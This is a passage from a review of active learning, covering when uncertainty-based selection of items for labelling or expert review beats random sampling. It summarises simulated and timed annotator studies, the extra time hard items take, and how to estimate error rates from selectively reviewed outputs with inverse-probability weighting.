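Each rule produces a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of labels. Researchers can compare two rules by their accuracy after the same number of labels, by the number of labels each needs to reach the same accuracy, or by the area under each curve. These measures can give very different impressions. Suppose random sampling reaches 80% accuracy with 3,000 labels and 81% with 6,000. A rule that reaches 81% with 3,000 labels needs half as many labels as random sampling, but it is only one percentage point more accurate with 3,000 labels. Papers tend to report the reduction in labels in the abstract. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) points out that a ratio of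 label counts assumes that both rules eventually reach the same accuracy, which they may not if selection has biased the training set.

Simulation is a good way to measure the gain per label because researchers can test every selection rule on the same pool many times without using more of the experts' time.

A simulated comparison can't measure the gain per hour, because revealing a stored label takes no time and every label is assumed to take the same effort. Hakimi and colleagues paid people $416 to label 5,000 comments, an average of 8.3 cents per label. They used that average to estimate that the 530 labels chosen by uncertainty cost $44. If uncertain comments take longer to judge, this estimate is too low.

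Simulations also leave out the time annotators spend waiting for a model to retrain. *ATGen* (Tsvigun, Vasilev and colleagues, 2025) recommends that teams with human annotators avoid this wait by choosing all the items in a single round before training. The selection then can't use anything the model learns from the new labels.

### Where chosen labels went further

*LLMAAA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to label training data for small BERT models, which learned to find names in Chinese and English text and to identify the relationship between two people. Each run began with 50 random items and added 50 more in each of nine rounds. With all 500 labels, models trained on the least confident items had an average F1 score of 79.2, compared with 75.3 for random items. Rules that selected uncertain items matched random selection with 30% to 40% of the data, or roughly 150 to 200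 labels.

Zhang and colleagues ran each condition only three times. On the relationships task, the gap was 4.4 points, but the standard deviation of the random selection runs was 6.5. The result for English names is more convincing, because the gap was 3.7 points and the standard deviations were 1.3 for random selection and 0.3 for least confidence.

*LLM on a Budget* (Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025), a Federal Reserve Board staff working paper, reports larger savings. The researchers trained five kinds of small classifier to copy the labels of a large model, Gemma-3-27B. One dataset held 125,179 public comments on Federal Reserve announcements and rules, sorted by the kind of person or organisation that wrote them. The other held 12,288 news headlines, sorted by whether they implied rising, falling or flat GDP.

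Their selection rule doesn't rank the whole pool. It draws an item at random and accepts it with a probability equal to its least-confidence score, 1 − p₁, so an item with a top probability of 0.6 has a 40% chance of acceptance. This keeps some easy items in the training set and reduces the risk of filling a batch with near-copies. These are the results for the public comments:

| Small model | Target | Labels needed with the rule | Labels needed at random | Saving |
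|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 80% balanced accuracy | 1,200 | Over 6,275 | At least 81% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 90% accuracy | 1,825 | Over 6,275 | At least 71% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 90% accuracy | 2,250 | Over 6,275 | At least 64% |
| Support vector machine | 90% accuracy | 875 | 2,075 | 58% |

The paper's headline figure, "up to 80%", comes from the first row. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. On ordinary accuracy for these comments, the random forest needed about as many labels with the rule as without it. On the headlines, it reached 75% accuracy with 2,200 labels chosen by the rule, but not with 6,150 chosen at random. DistilBERT, the only language model of the five, needed just 10% to 20% fewer labels with the rule, in a single run. Luccioli and colleagues set the targets at levels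 that their own rule could reach within the budget, up to a cap of 90%. This favours the rule, because it is guaranteed to reach every target and random sampling is not.

Both of these studies trained classifiers, but Tsvigun and colleagues tested models that write text, which is closer to the systems that experts review. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on trivia questions, school mathematics, reading comprehension and email summaries. On the trivia questions, random selection needed more than 12% of the dataset to match the results that the best selection rules achieved with 4%. The ratio was similar whether the labels were the dataset's own answers, which stood in for human work, or answers written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. On the mathematics questions, DeepSeek-R1's mistakes lowered every rule's results by several points, but the best rules still beat random selection.

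Three rules won consistently, and none of them ranks items by uncertainty alone:

- HUDS combines the model's uncertainty with a measure of how far each item lies from the centre of a group of items with similar uncertainty.
- HADAS estimates how prone the model is to making things up about each text.
- Facility Location picks a set of items that represents the whole pool and doesn't use uncertainty at all.

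Tsvigun and colleagues also tested a plain uncertainty rule, which ranks items by the length-adjusted probability of the model's answer, but they don't list it among the methods that performed best. They cite two earlier studies of text generation in which least confidence and entropy, which work well for classification, did no better than random selection and sometimes did worse. Their results are therefore good evidence for choosing training data carefully, but not for choosing it by uncertainty.

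In a related setup, a large model writes new training examples for a small one, based on what is useful to the small model. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) reports that random selection needed 33% to 100% more examples than the best rule (a saving of 25% to 50%). The best rule was identified separately for each comparison, and a team would not know in advance which one to use. Two rules that favor varied examples did little better than random selection.

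### Where random sampling kept up

Hakimi and colleagues tested whether selection helps when the task is subjective. They trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts. Crowdworkers and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, labelled the comments. They compared random sampling with entropy, BALD and two rules that select varied items, using four BERT-type language encoders and ten random seeds.

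No rule reliably beat random sampling. All four stayed within 0.04 of it on the area under the learning curve. Entropy came closest to a consistent advantage, with the largest area in 11 of the 12 combinations of encoder and label source, but its lead was small. With human labels, for example, the areas were 0.658 for entropy and 0.647 for random sampling. These are the F1 scores after 530 labels, averaged over the four encoders:

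| Source of the labels | Random | Entropy | Range of differences across encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 69.1 | 70.7 | +0.2 to +2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.4 | 70.6 | −2.6 to +1.9 |
| Qwen3.5 | 66.8 | 67.3 | −0.9 to +2.6 |

Entropy's advantage in the first row looks larger when measured in labels instead of points. Training on all 3,800 of the crowdworkers' labels gave an average of 73.2, so entropy closed about two-fifths of the gap between 530 random labels and the full set. If accuracy rises by a similar amount with each doubling of the labels, it would take about 1,100 random labels to match entropy's result. This estimate is rough because the differences are small, and the rows for the two language models show a much smaller advantage. Still, "no reliable advantage" and "half the labels" could describe the same result.

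The study's other finding is a bigger challenge to uncertainty-triggered review, because many cheap model labels usually worked better than a few well-chosen human ones. GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 comments in the filtered pool for $28, while the 3,800 human labels cost $316. Classifiers trained on the GPT-5.2 labels scored higher with three of the four encoders. With ModernGBERT, they scored 77.1, compared with 72.6 for classifiers trained on the human labels.

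This depends on having a model that labels about as well as the available people. The annotators were crowdworkers, and at 3,800 labels GPT-5.2 did clearly better with a prompt that split the task into two questions than with a single question. An organisation that hires experts because its models make mistakes the models can't detect doesn't have such a model. It would also need people to measure the results, as Hakimi and colleagues did with a test set that several people had labelled.

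Classifiers trained on the cheap labels from language models also tended to make more of their errors with high confidence. Confidence was above 90% for 2% to 14% of the errors made by classifiers trained on human labels, compared with 11% to 30% for those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. A review queue based on low confidence would therefore miss more of the errors made by classifiers trained on language models' labels.

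**Preference training.** *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection in online direct preference optimisation (DPO). In this method, a model writes several answers to a prompt, a judge says which of two answers is better, and training makes the preferred answer more likely. The process then repeats with new answers from the model. The experiments used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. Other models supplied all the preferences.

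The selection rule first took the prompts on which the model's answers had the highest entropy. From those, it took the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implied reward, the training method's measure of how strongly the model prefers one answer. This second stage was the opposite of uncertainty sampling, because it picked pairs for which the model had a strong preference. *CoAct* (2026) describes a version that takes the pairs the model is least certain about. A poor result for the two-stage rule is therefore weaker evidence against uncertainty sampling than it first appears.

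The rule gave negligible gains in win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to the original model's. For Qwen3-1.7B, both methods had win rates of around 50% to 60% when a strong reward model was the judge, with no meaningful difference between them, and the rule did worse than random selection when GPT-5-mini was the judge. Each cycle of selecting, labelling and updating also took about 20 times as long with the rule.

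That slowdown is a strong argument against selection when another model supplies the labels, because those labels are quick and cheap. It matters less when experts supply them, since an hour of computing usually costs less than an hour of an expert's time. It could still be a problem if the experts have to wait for each batch.

The rule did help one model, Gemma-2B. When it trained on harmlessness with random pairs, its average score on standard ability tests fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. The standard deviations were 15.9 and 14.1, because only some runs collapsed. With pairs selected by the rule, the score changed by +0.1 and −0.4 points. The differences between random and selected pairs were much smaller for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. Oh and colleagues conclude that the rule may make training steadier for fragile models but doesn't make it more efficient. They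 leave open whether this holds for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

### Sending only some preference and step labels to people

A team can also let a language model label everything and ask people to check the doubtful cases. Xia and colleagues describe a version in which a separate verifier rates the model's labels and people redo the ones it rates lowest.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of targeting with placing the same number of human labels at random. GPT-4o first labelled which answer in each pair people would prefer, and a reward model (a model that scores answers) learned from those labels. The method then ranked the pairs by how much the reward model agreed with GPT-4o's label. It automatically flipped the labels the reward model disagreed with most and sent the next group to people. On a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, human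 labels for 6% of the data raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%. Accuracy rose 15.9 times as much per human label as with random placement, and 5.3 times as much on a dataset of summaries.

Those ratios are less impressive in light of what else the method does. It repeats each human label four times in the training data, so that the model gives it more weight, and it leaves out many of GPT-4o's doubtful labels. Xu and colleagues tested what happens without these two steps, starting from the labels of the smaller GPT-4o mini. These are the accuracies after five rounds:

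| Version | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before any rounds | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, without the two extra steps | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Human labels on well-chosen items had almost no effect by themselves. The random comparison, which Xu and colleagues call a "strawman", only mixes random human labels with GPT-4o's. The reported advantage therefore comes from the selection and the extra steps combined, and a fair test of the selection would apply the same steps to the random labels.

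The "human" labels also came from existing datasets, and Xu and colleagues changed some of them. Annotators' mistakes were mixed in with the hard cases that the method sends to people, so they trained a reward model on all the original labels and flipped every label that didn't match its predictions. This changed the labels for 25% of the conversations and 20% of the summaries. Real experts would presumably make some of those mistakes, so the method's gains would probably be smaller in practice.

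Step labels take even more expert work than preferences, because an expert has to check each line of a mathematical solution to mark where the reasoning first goes wrong. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find the first wrong step. The model has many output layers, each making its own prediction. They sent a solution for labelling if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average prediction was less than 95% confident or the predictions differed too much.

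With a pool of 100,000 solutions, training on the half this rule selected matched training on all of them and beat training on a random half by 3.3%. The thresholds were the best of twelve combinations tested, but most of the others also beat random selection. Using both average confidence and disagreement worked better than using either alone.

In a second comparison, Duan and colleagues used a pool of more than a million solutions. They trained the same model on either 256,000 solutions that the rule had kept or 256,000 random ones, and the kept solutions gave consistently better results. This is some of the best evidence for uncertainty sampling with language models. But the labels came from the reasoning model QwQ-32B, so it shows how to reduce computing rather than expert work.

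*CropReward* (2026) uses disagreement among models to decide how many people should label each item. Five models voted on which of two ways to crop a photograph looked better. Two people judged each pair on which the models were unanimous, four judged each pair with one dissenting vote or a three-way split of 3, 1 and 1, and six judged the most divided pairs. The extra labels on contested pairs help show how opinion divides. Testing whether this allocation improves the model would require a comparison with the same total number of labels spread evenly over all 106,995 pairs.

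### Why the results differ

Rare classes explain part of the split. *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift* (2026) used a task that marks which pixels in an image belong to a target, and varied how common the target was in the pool of images. On two of the three datasets, the clear gains over random sampling came mostly when the target was rare in the pool, and shrank as the target became more common. How common the target was in the test set made little difference. The Federal Reserve paper fits this pattern only in part. On the public comments, selection improved the random forest's balanced accuracy, which depends heavily on rare classes, but not its ordinary accuracy. On the news headlines, it improved both.

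Hakimi and colleagues offer a different explanation for their own result. A language model had already filtered the TikTok comments down to those about immigration, which left less for a selection rule to find. This may be another form of the rare-class explanation. GPT-5.2 labelled 5,651 comments as hostile, which is about 2% of the 277,902 comments before filtering but 22% of those that remained. A check of 500 comments that the filter had removed found no hostile ones. The filter had therefore already removed most of the non-hostile comments that uncertainty sampling would otherwise have helped to avoid. The study didn't run the selection rules on the unfiltered comments, so this explanation is untested. A team that sends only complaints or high-risk topics to its review system could likewise see less benefit from uncertainty sampling.

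Another possibility is that uncertainty sampling wastes labels on items a model can't learn from, either because they are unusual or because people disagree about them. Label noise seems to matter. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several methods for learning what people want from a simulated robot or other controlled system. Selection often helped the paper's own method when the preferences were artificial and error-free, but with real preferences from crowdworkers, none of the methods did better with selection than with random sampling.

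The TikTok task was noisy too. Even the classifiers trained on all 3,800 human labels got about a fifth of the test comments wrong. Under Mussmann and Liang's formula, a label chosen by uncertainty sampling is worth only 1.25 to 2.5 random labels at that error rate, so a small gain would be expected. The formula describes a simpler classifier, but it suggests that the task itself may have limited the saving, regardless of the filter's effect.

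The TikTok study provides less evidence that unlearnable items filled the batches. The classifiers misclassified a few comments in at least nine of ten runs, whichever source had labelled the training data. One was a sarcastic remark that could be mocking either tolerance or demands for cultural assimilation. The classifiers misclassified it with a confidence of 0.88 to 0.94, so uncertainty sampling would have been unlikely to choose it.

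Uncertainty scores can also be poor guides on unfamiliar data. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) took models that predict the properties of materials and tried to improve them on kinds of compound they had not seen in training. For compounds containing fluorine, which were very different from the training data, none of the methods tested for estimating uncertainty led to better choices than random sampling. A company that launches a new product could face the same problem, because its model's uncertainty scores would be least reliable on the questions that most need expert labels.

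Oh and colleagues propose that modern language models learn so much in pretraining that almost any sample is enough to adjust their behaviour. This is consistent with some results, since DistilBERT gained least in the Federal Reserve paper, and *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026) found that uncertainty sampling mattered most where a pretrained model's initial guesses were less reliable. But pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the BERT models in *LLMAAA* and the Qwen models in the text-generation and step-label experiments were also pretrained and gained a lot from selection. Even the simple classifiers in the Federal Reserve paper used text representations from a pretrained model. Luccioli and colleagues suggest that overconfident probabilities also contributed to DistilBERT's small gain. Overconfidence matters particularly for their rule, which uses the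 probability directly to decide whether to accept an item.

Weak comparisons probably exaggerate some of the gains. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* cites a finding that the reported performance of random sampling varies by up to 13% between studies that use the same dataset and settings, so one unlucky random run can make a useless selection rule look good. The review treats repeated random runs as the minimum standard. The DistilBERT comparison used one run, *LLMAAA* used three, and the TikTok study, which found one of the smallest gains, used ten. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) repeats its training with 50 random seeds. Repetition would not fix the comparison in *RLTHF*, where the randomly chosen labels didn't get the extra training steps that made the deliberately chosen ones effective.

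## Timed studies of annotators

To find out whether a selection rule saves time as well as labels, researchers have to time people at work. For two methods that reach the same quality:

time saved = 1 − (chosen labels × seconds per chosen label) / (random labels × seconds per random label)

In the earlier example of 600 minutes against 450, this gives 1 − 600/450 = −33%, a loss of time.

Some researchers give annotators the same number of minutes with each selection method and compare the resulting models. Others record how long people take to label every item in a dataset, then replay selection methods against the recorded times. Replaying is easy to repeat, but it can't show how people react to a long run of hard items. Most of these studies are at least seven years old, and their uncertainty scores came from small models that tag features of a text, such as names, medical terms or parts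 of speech.

### Two nurses, two hours per method

In *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition* (Chen, Lask and colleagues, 2017), two nurses marked every medical problem, treatment and lab test in sentences from hospital notes. Each nurse spent 120 minutes on random sentences and, a week later, 120 minutes on sentences chosen by a selection rule. The model retrained in the background once at least five new sentences had come in, so the nurses never had to wait.

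The rule, CAUSE, combines uncertainty with variety. It sorts the sentences into clusters by topic, ranks the clusters by average uncertainty, and takes the most uncertain sentence from each of the top clusters. Chen and colleagues chose it because it did best in a simulation that assumed every word takes equally long to annotate. CAUSE had an area under the learning curve of 0.839, compared with 0.812 for random sampling and 0.782 for plain uncertainty sampling, which came last.

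With real nurses, the advantage disappeared:

| | Nurse 1, random | Nurse 1, CAUSE | Nurse 2, random | Nurse 2, CAUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences labelled | 655 | 232 | 651 | 240 |
| Seconds per sentence | 11 | 31 | 11 | 30 |
| Words per sentence | 12.2 | 27.0 | 11.3 | 27.0 |
| Terms marked per minute | 7.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Area under the learning curve | 0.812 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.831 |
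| Final F1 score | 0.680 | 0.666 | 0.682 | 0.691 |

With CAUSE, Nurse 1 got nearly as good a model from 65% fewer sentences, but each sentence took 2.8 times as long. If we treat the two models as equally good, the fraction of time saved is 1 − (232 × 31)/(655 × 11), or about zero.

The chosen sentences took longer to annotate than random ones because they were longer (2.2 times as long for nurse 1) and because each word took more time (27% more for nurse 1 and 15% more for nurse 2). The extra time per word probably came from having more to mark, since the chosen sentences had more medical terms per word and both nurses marked terms at a fairly steady rate. The simulation left out this extra time because it used a constant time per word. In two hours of actual annotation, nurse 1 got through 21% fewer words with CAUSE than with random sentences, and nurse 2 got through 12% fewer.

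The study provides limited evidence because it had only two nurses, with one run each. Both annotated the random sentences first, so the extra practice should, if anything, have helped CAUSE. Nurse 2 marked terms 7% faster in the second week, while nurse 1 slowed down by 2%. That difference alone might explain why CAUSE did better than random selection for one nurse and worse for the other.

*Active Learning for Named Entity Recognition in Clinical Text* reports a more favourable user study, in which a new selection rule beat random sampling and saved up to about 26.5% of real annotation time for one of the users. The corresponding simulation had estimated 33.3%.

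### Replaying recorded times

In *Annotation Time Stamps*, Tomanek and Hahn recorded how long two linguistics students took to mark the names of people, places and organisations in 3,113 sentences of news about plane crashes. The students saw the sentences in shuffled order. They used keyboard shortcuts so that the times would reflect their decisions more than their mouse use. Times varied widely even for short phrases. In one block of 500 noun phrases, a student averaged 1.37 seconds per phrase, but the slowest phrase took 10.2 seconds.

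Tomanek and Hahn then replayed plain uncertainty sampling and random sampling 20 times each, using one student's times. These are the amounts of labelling that each method needed to reach an F1 score of 0.89:

| | Random | Uncertainty | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and punctuation marks | 60,015 | 32,513 | 46% |
| Seconds of annotation | about 13,000 | 8,728 | 33% |

Each chosen word took about 24% longer to annotate than a random one, a slowdown similar to the nurses'. The two studies differ mainly in how much selection reduced the number of words needed. Nurse 1 needed about 21% fewer words for a similar model, but the slower pace cancelled out that reduction. In this study the reduction was 46%, so annotation took less time overall despite the slower pace.

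Part of the reason may be that the nurses' trial was short. It ended after 6,000 to 8,000 words, at an F1 score of about 0.68, when a model is still learning a lot from almost any sentence. *Active Learning with a Human In The Loop* (Clancy, Bayer and Kozierok, 2012) simulated a similar task and found no visible difference per word between uncertainty sampling and random sampling at the start. Uncertainty sampling pulled ahead only after several thousand words. If that holds generally, uncertainty sampling is least likely to save time in a small first round of review, which is when a team is most likely to test it.

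### Choosing by value per minute

If some items take much longer to review than others, a selection rule can account for this, most simply by dividing each item's uncertainty by the number of seconds it is likely to take. A sentence with an uncertainty score of 0.9 that takes 30 seconds gets 0.03 per second, while one with a score of 0.5 that takes 10 seconds gets 0.05, so the annotator reviews the second sentence first.

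*A Comparison of Models for Cost-Sensitive Active Learning* (Tomanek and Hahn, 2010) tested this on the same recorded times. Random sampling needed over 6,060 seconds of annotation to reach an F1 score of 0.85, while a rule based on value per second needed 3,410, a saving of 44%. The saving rose to 54% when annotators labelled only the words the model was unsure of in each chosen sentence and the model labelled the rest.

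These figures are optimistic, because the rule was given the exact time each sentence would take. Even so, it beat ordinary uncertainty sampling only during roughly the first 2,500 to 4,000 seconds. Tomanek and Hahn think their dataset was too small and ran out of sentences that were both quick and informative. A company with millions of outputs would be less likely to run out.

Dividing the raw least-confidence score by annotation time did worse than random sampling, because a score twice as high doesn't mean that a label is twice as useful. This rule worked only after Tomanek and Hahn rescaled the score so that high values counted for far more. They also tried leaving out slow sentences. With a limit of 7.5 seconds, which removed the slowest quarter, the F1 score could not rise above 0.84, compared with 0.88 for a limit of 15 seconds, because some of what the model needed to learn was only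 in the slow sentences.

A live system has to predict annotation times, which has proved difficult. Clancy and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Settles, Craven and Friedland whose predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual times. On a word-tagging task, a selection rule using these predictions still did worse than random sampling, and it did better only when given the actual times. Tomanek and Hahn suspect that the rule's confidence score also contributed, since it seems to have been like the raw score that failed in their own test. Clancy and colleagues' own predictions had a correlation of only 0.75 with the actual times, even though they used information available only after annotation, such as the number of changes the annotator made.

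Wei, Chen and colleagues (2019) had more success in *Cost-aware active learning for named entity recognition in clinical text*. They estimated how long each sentence would take to annotate from its vocabulary and grammar, and added the estimate to CAUSE. With the new rule, people annotating hospital notes needed 20.5% to 30.2% less time to achieve the same result as with random sampling.

This is the best evidence that selection can save annotators time in practice. However, the live test compared the new rule only with random sampling, not with the original CAUSE, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the time estimates. In simulation, the new rule's area under the learning curve was up to 4.9% higher than that of rules that ignored time and up to 5.6% higher than that of random sampling.

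### Savings in modelled hours

Some of the largest reported savings in hours were calculated with formulas, not timed. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, report that active learning needed 77% fewer hours than random sampling to train a part-of-speech tagger to 96.5% accuracy. They calculated the hours from each sentence's length and the number of corrections it needed. Their formula came from a web-based study of annotators with varied skill, which Ringger, Carmen and colleagues describe in *Assessing the Costs of Machine-Assisted Corpus Annotation through a User Study*. Using this formula is better than assuming that every sentence takes the same time, but nobody spent those hours labelling the chosen sentences.

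The times in a recent example, Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya (2026), in *CAL-Log*, are also modelled. Their rule divides the entropy of a classifier's prediction by an estimate of the annotation time:

estimated time = α + β log(1 + length)

Here α is the fixed time it takes to switch to a new item and β reflects how fast the annotator reads. The software updates both after every five labels. The logarithm is based on the assumption that people skim long texts, so a 500-word document takes only about 1.6 times as long as a 50-word one.

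Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya simulated annotators who don't skim, to avoid testing the rule with its own formula. The simulated annotators take 3 seconds per item plus 0.24 seconds per word, with some random variation, and slow down by 15% of their starting pace for every 5,000 words they read. The 500-word document takes them about eight times as long as the 50-word one.

On the six datasets where the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.80, CAL-Log took an average of 38 simulated minutes, compared with 94 for random sampling and 149 for entropy sampling. Entropy's poor result comes mostly from one set of long film reviews, where it took 538 minutes and random sampling took 230. Without that dataset, entropy and random sampling are nearly tied, averaging 71 and 67 minutes. CAL-Log's average falls to 26 minutes, so its advantage doesn't depend on the film reviews.

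There are reasons to be wary of that advantage. The simulated times depend almost entirely on document length, so a rule that prefers short documents is bound to look good. A simpler version that divides by length alone was slightly faster, at 32 minutes. Some of the numbers are also hard to explain. Each run had a budget of 120 minutes, yet some reported times are far longer. The average F1 score for random sampling across all ten datasets falls from 0.594 after 30 minutes to 0.294 after 60, even though the model has only gained labels.

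Kariyakaranage and Athuraliya also had 42 people use a live version to label film reviews. Of these, 30 said the software's description of their reading style at least partly matched their own view. The test didn't measure whether the rule saved them time.

### Expertise, mistakes and fatigue

The time that selection saves also depends on who does the labelling. In *How well does active learning actually work?*, Baldridge and Palmer (2009) timed two linguists as they labelled the grammatical parts of words in Uspanteko, a Mayan language. The expert, who had worked extensively on the language and spoke a closely related one, averaged 4.1 seconds per word part. The non-expert, who had never worked on it and used a dictionary, averaged 8.0 seconds.

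Each linguist labelled 56 rounds of 60 clauses. Every round included clauses chosen at random and clauses chosen by uncertainty, both with and without the model's suggested labels. Mixing the conditions in this way avoids the order problem in the nurses' trial. The table shows how much each condition reduced the model's average error over the first 12,500 seconds (about three and a half hours), compared with random selection and no suggestions:

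| Selection | Suggestions | Expert | Non-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | No | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| Random | Yes | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| Uncertainty | Yes | 6.2% | −2.6% |

Without suggestions, uncertainty sampling helped both linguists by a similar, modest amount. Baldridge and Palmer report in their abstract that the non-expert did best with random selection and suggestions, but over this period uncertainty sampling without suggestions was slightly ahead. The linguists differed most clearly when uncertainty sampling was combined with suggestions (last row), which worked well for the expert but worse than using neither for the non-expert.

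Uncertain clauses also led to more mistakes. Without suggestions, the expert's labels matched the existing ones 70% of the time on random clauses and 61% on uncertain ones. The non-expert's matched 74% and 60% of the time. Some of the expert's mismatches reflect a newer analysis of the language rather than errors, but the two linguists also agreed with each other less on uncertain clauses. Among clauses both had labelled, their labels matched on 84% of word parts in the random ones and 62% in the uncertain ones, although the random figure comes from only 39 clauses. Hachey, Alex and Becker, in *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task*, found the same pattern in astronomy texts, where annotators agreed less on selected data and took longer per word.

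The gains in the table already account for these mistakes, because the model trained on the linguists' actual labels. A team that needs each label to be right needs more expert time. If it sends every uncertain item to two experts and every randomly chosen item to one, an uncertain item takes twice as much expert time even when experts label both kinds at the same speed.

Fatigue could slow experts down further, but these studies give little evidence of how much. Wei and colleagues report that tiredness and the annotators' physical and mental condition noticeably affected their results. Chen and colleagues gave the nurses a break after every half hour, and Tomanek and Hahn told their students not to work for long stretches, so the measured times come from rested people. An expert who spends a whole day on hard cases may slow down more than one who also sees easy cases, and short sessions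 would then underestimate the slowdown.

### Reviewing a draft

Experts who review a generative model's outputs usually start from a finished answer. This speeds up the work overall, but it can increase the time that uncertain items take relative to random ones, because repairing a bad answer takes longer than approving a good one.

In the earlier example, 5% of all answers are wrong, but 30% of those in the review queue are. If an expert needs two minutes to approve a correct answer and eight to fix a wrong one, a random answer takes an average of 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 8 = 2.3 minutes, and a queued answer takes 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8 minutes. When the answers are used to train a model, the queue would therefore save expert time only if it cut the number of labels needed by more than about 40%. If the experts instead wrote every answer from scratch in eight minutes, any reduction in labels would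 save time.

The queue is still useful for correcting errors. An expert finds one wrong answer every 46 minutes when reviewing random answers, and one every 13 minutes when reviewing the queue. The queue yields six times as many wrong answers per answer reviewed, but 3.6 times as many per hour. The hourly advantage would shrink if correct answers in the queue also took longer to check, which seems likely.

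Clancy and colleagues at the research organisation MITRE found evidence of this effect in text that a model had already tagged. They timed eight co-workers correcting the tags and found that the number of changes predicted the time better than the number of words did. They then reran their simulations, counting the changes each sentence needed. By that measure, choosing the sentences the model was least confident about did worse than random sampling, and choosing by margin did about as well as random. MITRE left active learning out of its annotation software, partly for this reason. But a correct sentence adds nothing to a count of changes, even though someone still has to read it. Random samples contain more correct sentences, so the count probably makes random sampling look better than it is.

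The eight colleagues spent 35 minutes correcting whole documents and 35 minutes correcting sentences one at a time. The study didn't compare uncertain sentences with random ones. The separate sentences improved the model more per word, but whole documents improved it slightly more per minute. Clancy et al. warn that their statistical test may overstate this difference. It could still matter for a review queue that takes single answers from many conversations, since the expert has to read a new context for each one.

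Evidence is mixed on whether a model's suggestions help annotators with hard items. In one test with 73 hospital discharge summaries, correcting suggestions took about 20% less time than annotating from scratch, on top of a saving of up to 28% from choosing which text to annotate. In Baldridge and Palmer's study, suggestions on uncertain clauses made almost no difference to the expert and made the non-expert's results about 10% worse. Suggestions are least reliable where the model is uncertain, and someone who doesn't know the subject well is more likely to accept a wrong one.

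None of these studies timed experts reviewing a generative model's answers selected by the model's uncertainty. The slowdown of 15% to 27% per word came from marking terms and names, which an annotator can usually do from the sentence alone. Checking a written answer may require looking up a source, and a wrong figure in a fluent paragraph can take much longer to find than to fix.

A team can measure its own slowdown by logging the time experts spend on queued answers and on a random sample.

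## Estimating error rates from selectively reviewed outputs

A team can't estimate a system's error rate from its review queue alone, because the queue contains a disproportionate share of the errors. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and experts review the 100 most uncertain. They find 40 errors, and the other 900 outputs contain 45 undetected errors. The system's true error rate is 85/1,000 = 8.5%, but the rate among the reviewed outputs is 40%.

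The queue's error rate can also rise when the model improves. Suppose the next version of the model makes 60 errors instead of 85, and better uncertainty scores place 45 of the 60 in the queue. The true error rate has fallen from 8.5% to 6%, but the queue's error rate has risen from 40% to 45%.

A random sample of the unflagged outputs fixes this. In the original example, suppose experts also review a random 180 of the 900 unflagged outputs and find 9 errors. They checked one output in five, so the 900 contain an estimated 9 × 5 = 45 errors. Adding the 40 errors from the queue gives 85, for an estimated error rate of 8.5%. About 95% of such samples would give an estimate within 2.6 percentage points of the true rate.

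### Weighting by the chance of selection

The same method works when every output has a different chance of review:

estimated error rate = (1/N) × Σ eᵢ/πᵢ

The estimated error rate is (1/N) Σ eᵢ/πᵢ, where the sum runs over the reviewed outputs, N is the total number of outputs, eᵢ is 1 if output i is wrong and 0 if it is right, and πᵢ is the probability that output i was selected for review. Dividing by πᵢ is called inverse-probability weighting. An error with a 20% chance of selection enters the sum one time in five and counts as five errors when it does, so on average it counts once.

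The formula omits any output that had no chance of selection, and no weighting can correct for this. If experts review only the 100 most uncertain of 1,000 outputs and find 40 errors, the estimate is 40/1,000 = 4%, whether the other 900 outputs contain 45 errors or 450. When the chance of selection is very small but not zero, a single error can change the estimate substantially. An error with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 errors, so finding it would raise the estimate for 1,000 outputs by 10 percentage points.

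The software also has to record each πᵢ when it selects outputs. If an expert adds an output to the queue because it looks odd, its chance of selection is unknown, so it can't go into the sum.

### When unequal chances help

Reviewing some outputs more often than others can make the estimate more or less accurate, depending on how well the score predicts errors. These are the standard errors for different ways of spending 280 reviews on the 1,000 outputs, with 85 errors in every case:

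| Outputs reviewed | Errors among the 100 flagged | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 280 at random | Any number | 1.4 |
| All 100 flagged, 180 of the rest | 40 | 1.3 |
| 56 flagged, 224 of the rest | 40 | 1.2 |
| All 100 flagged, 180 of the rest | 8 | 1.7 |

In the last row, the score is useless because the flagged outputs are wrong about as often as the others. Experts use 100 reviews on a tenth of the outputs, and the estimate is only as accurate as one from about 216 random reviews.

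Even with a good score, the gain is small. Under the most accurate design in the table, experts review only about half the flagged outputs, which would leave about 18 of the queue's errors uncorrected. A team that wants to correct errors should review the whole queue, even though its estimate will be slightly less accurate.

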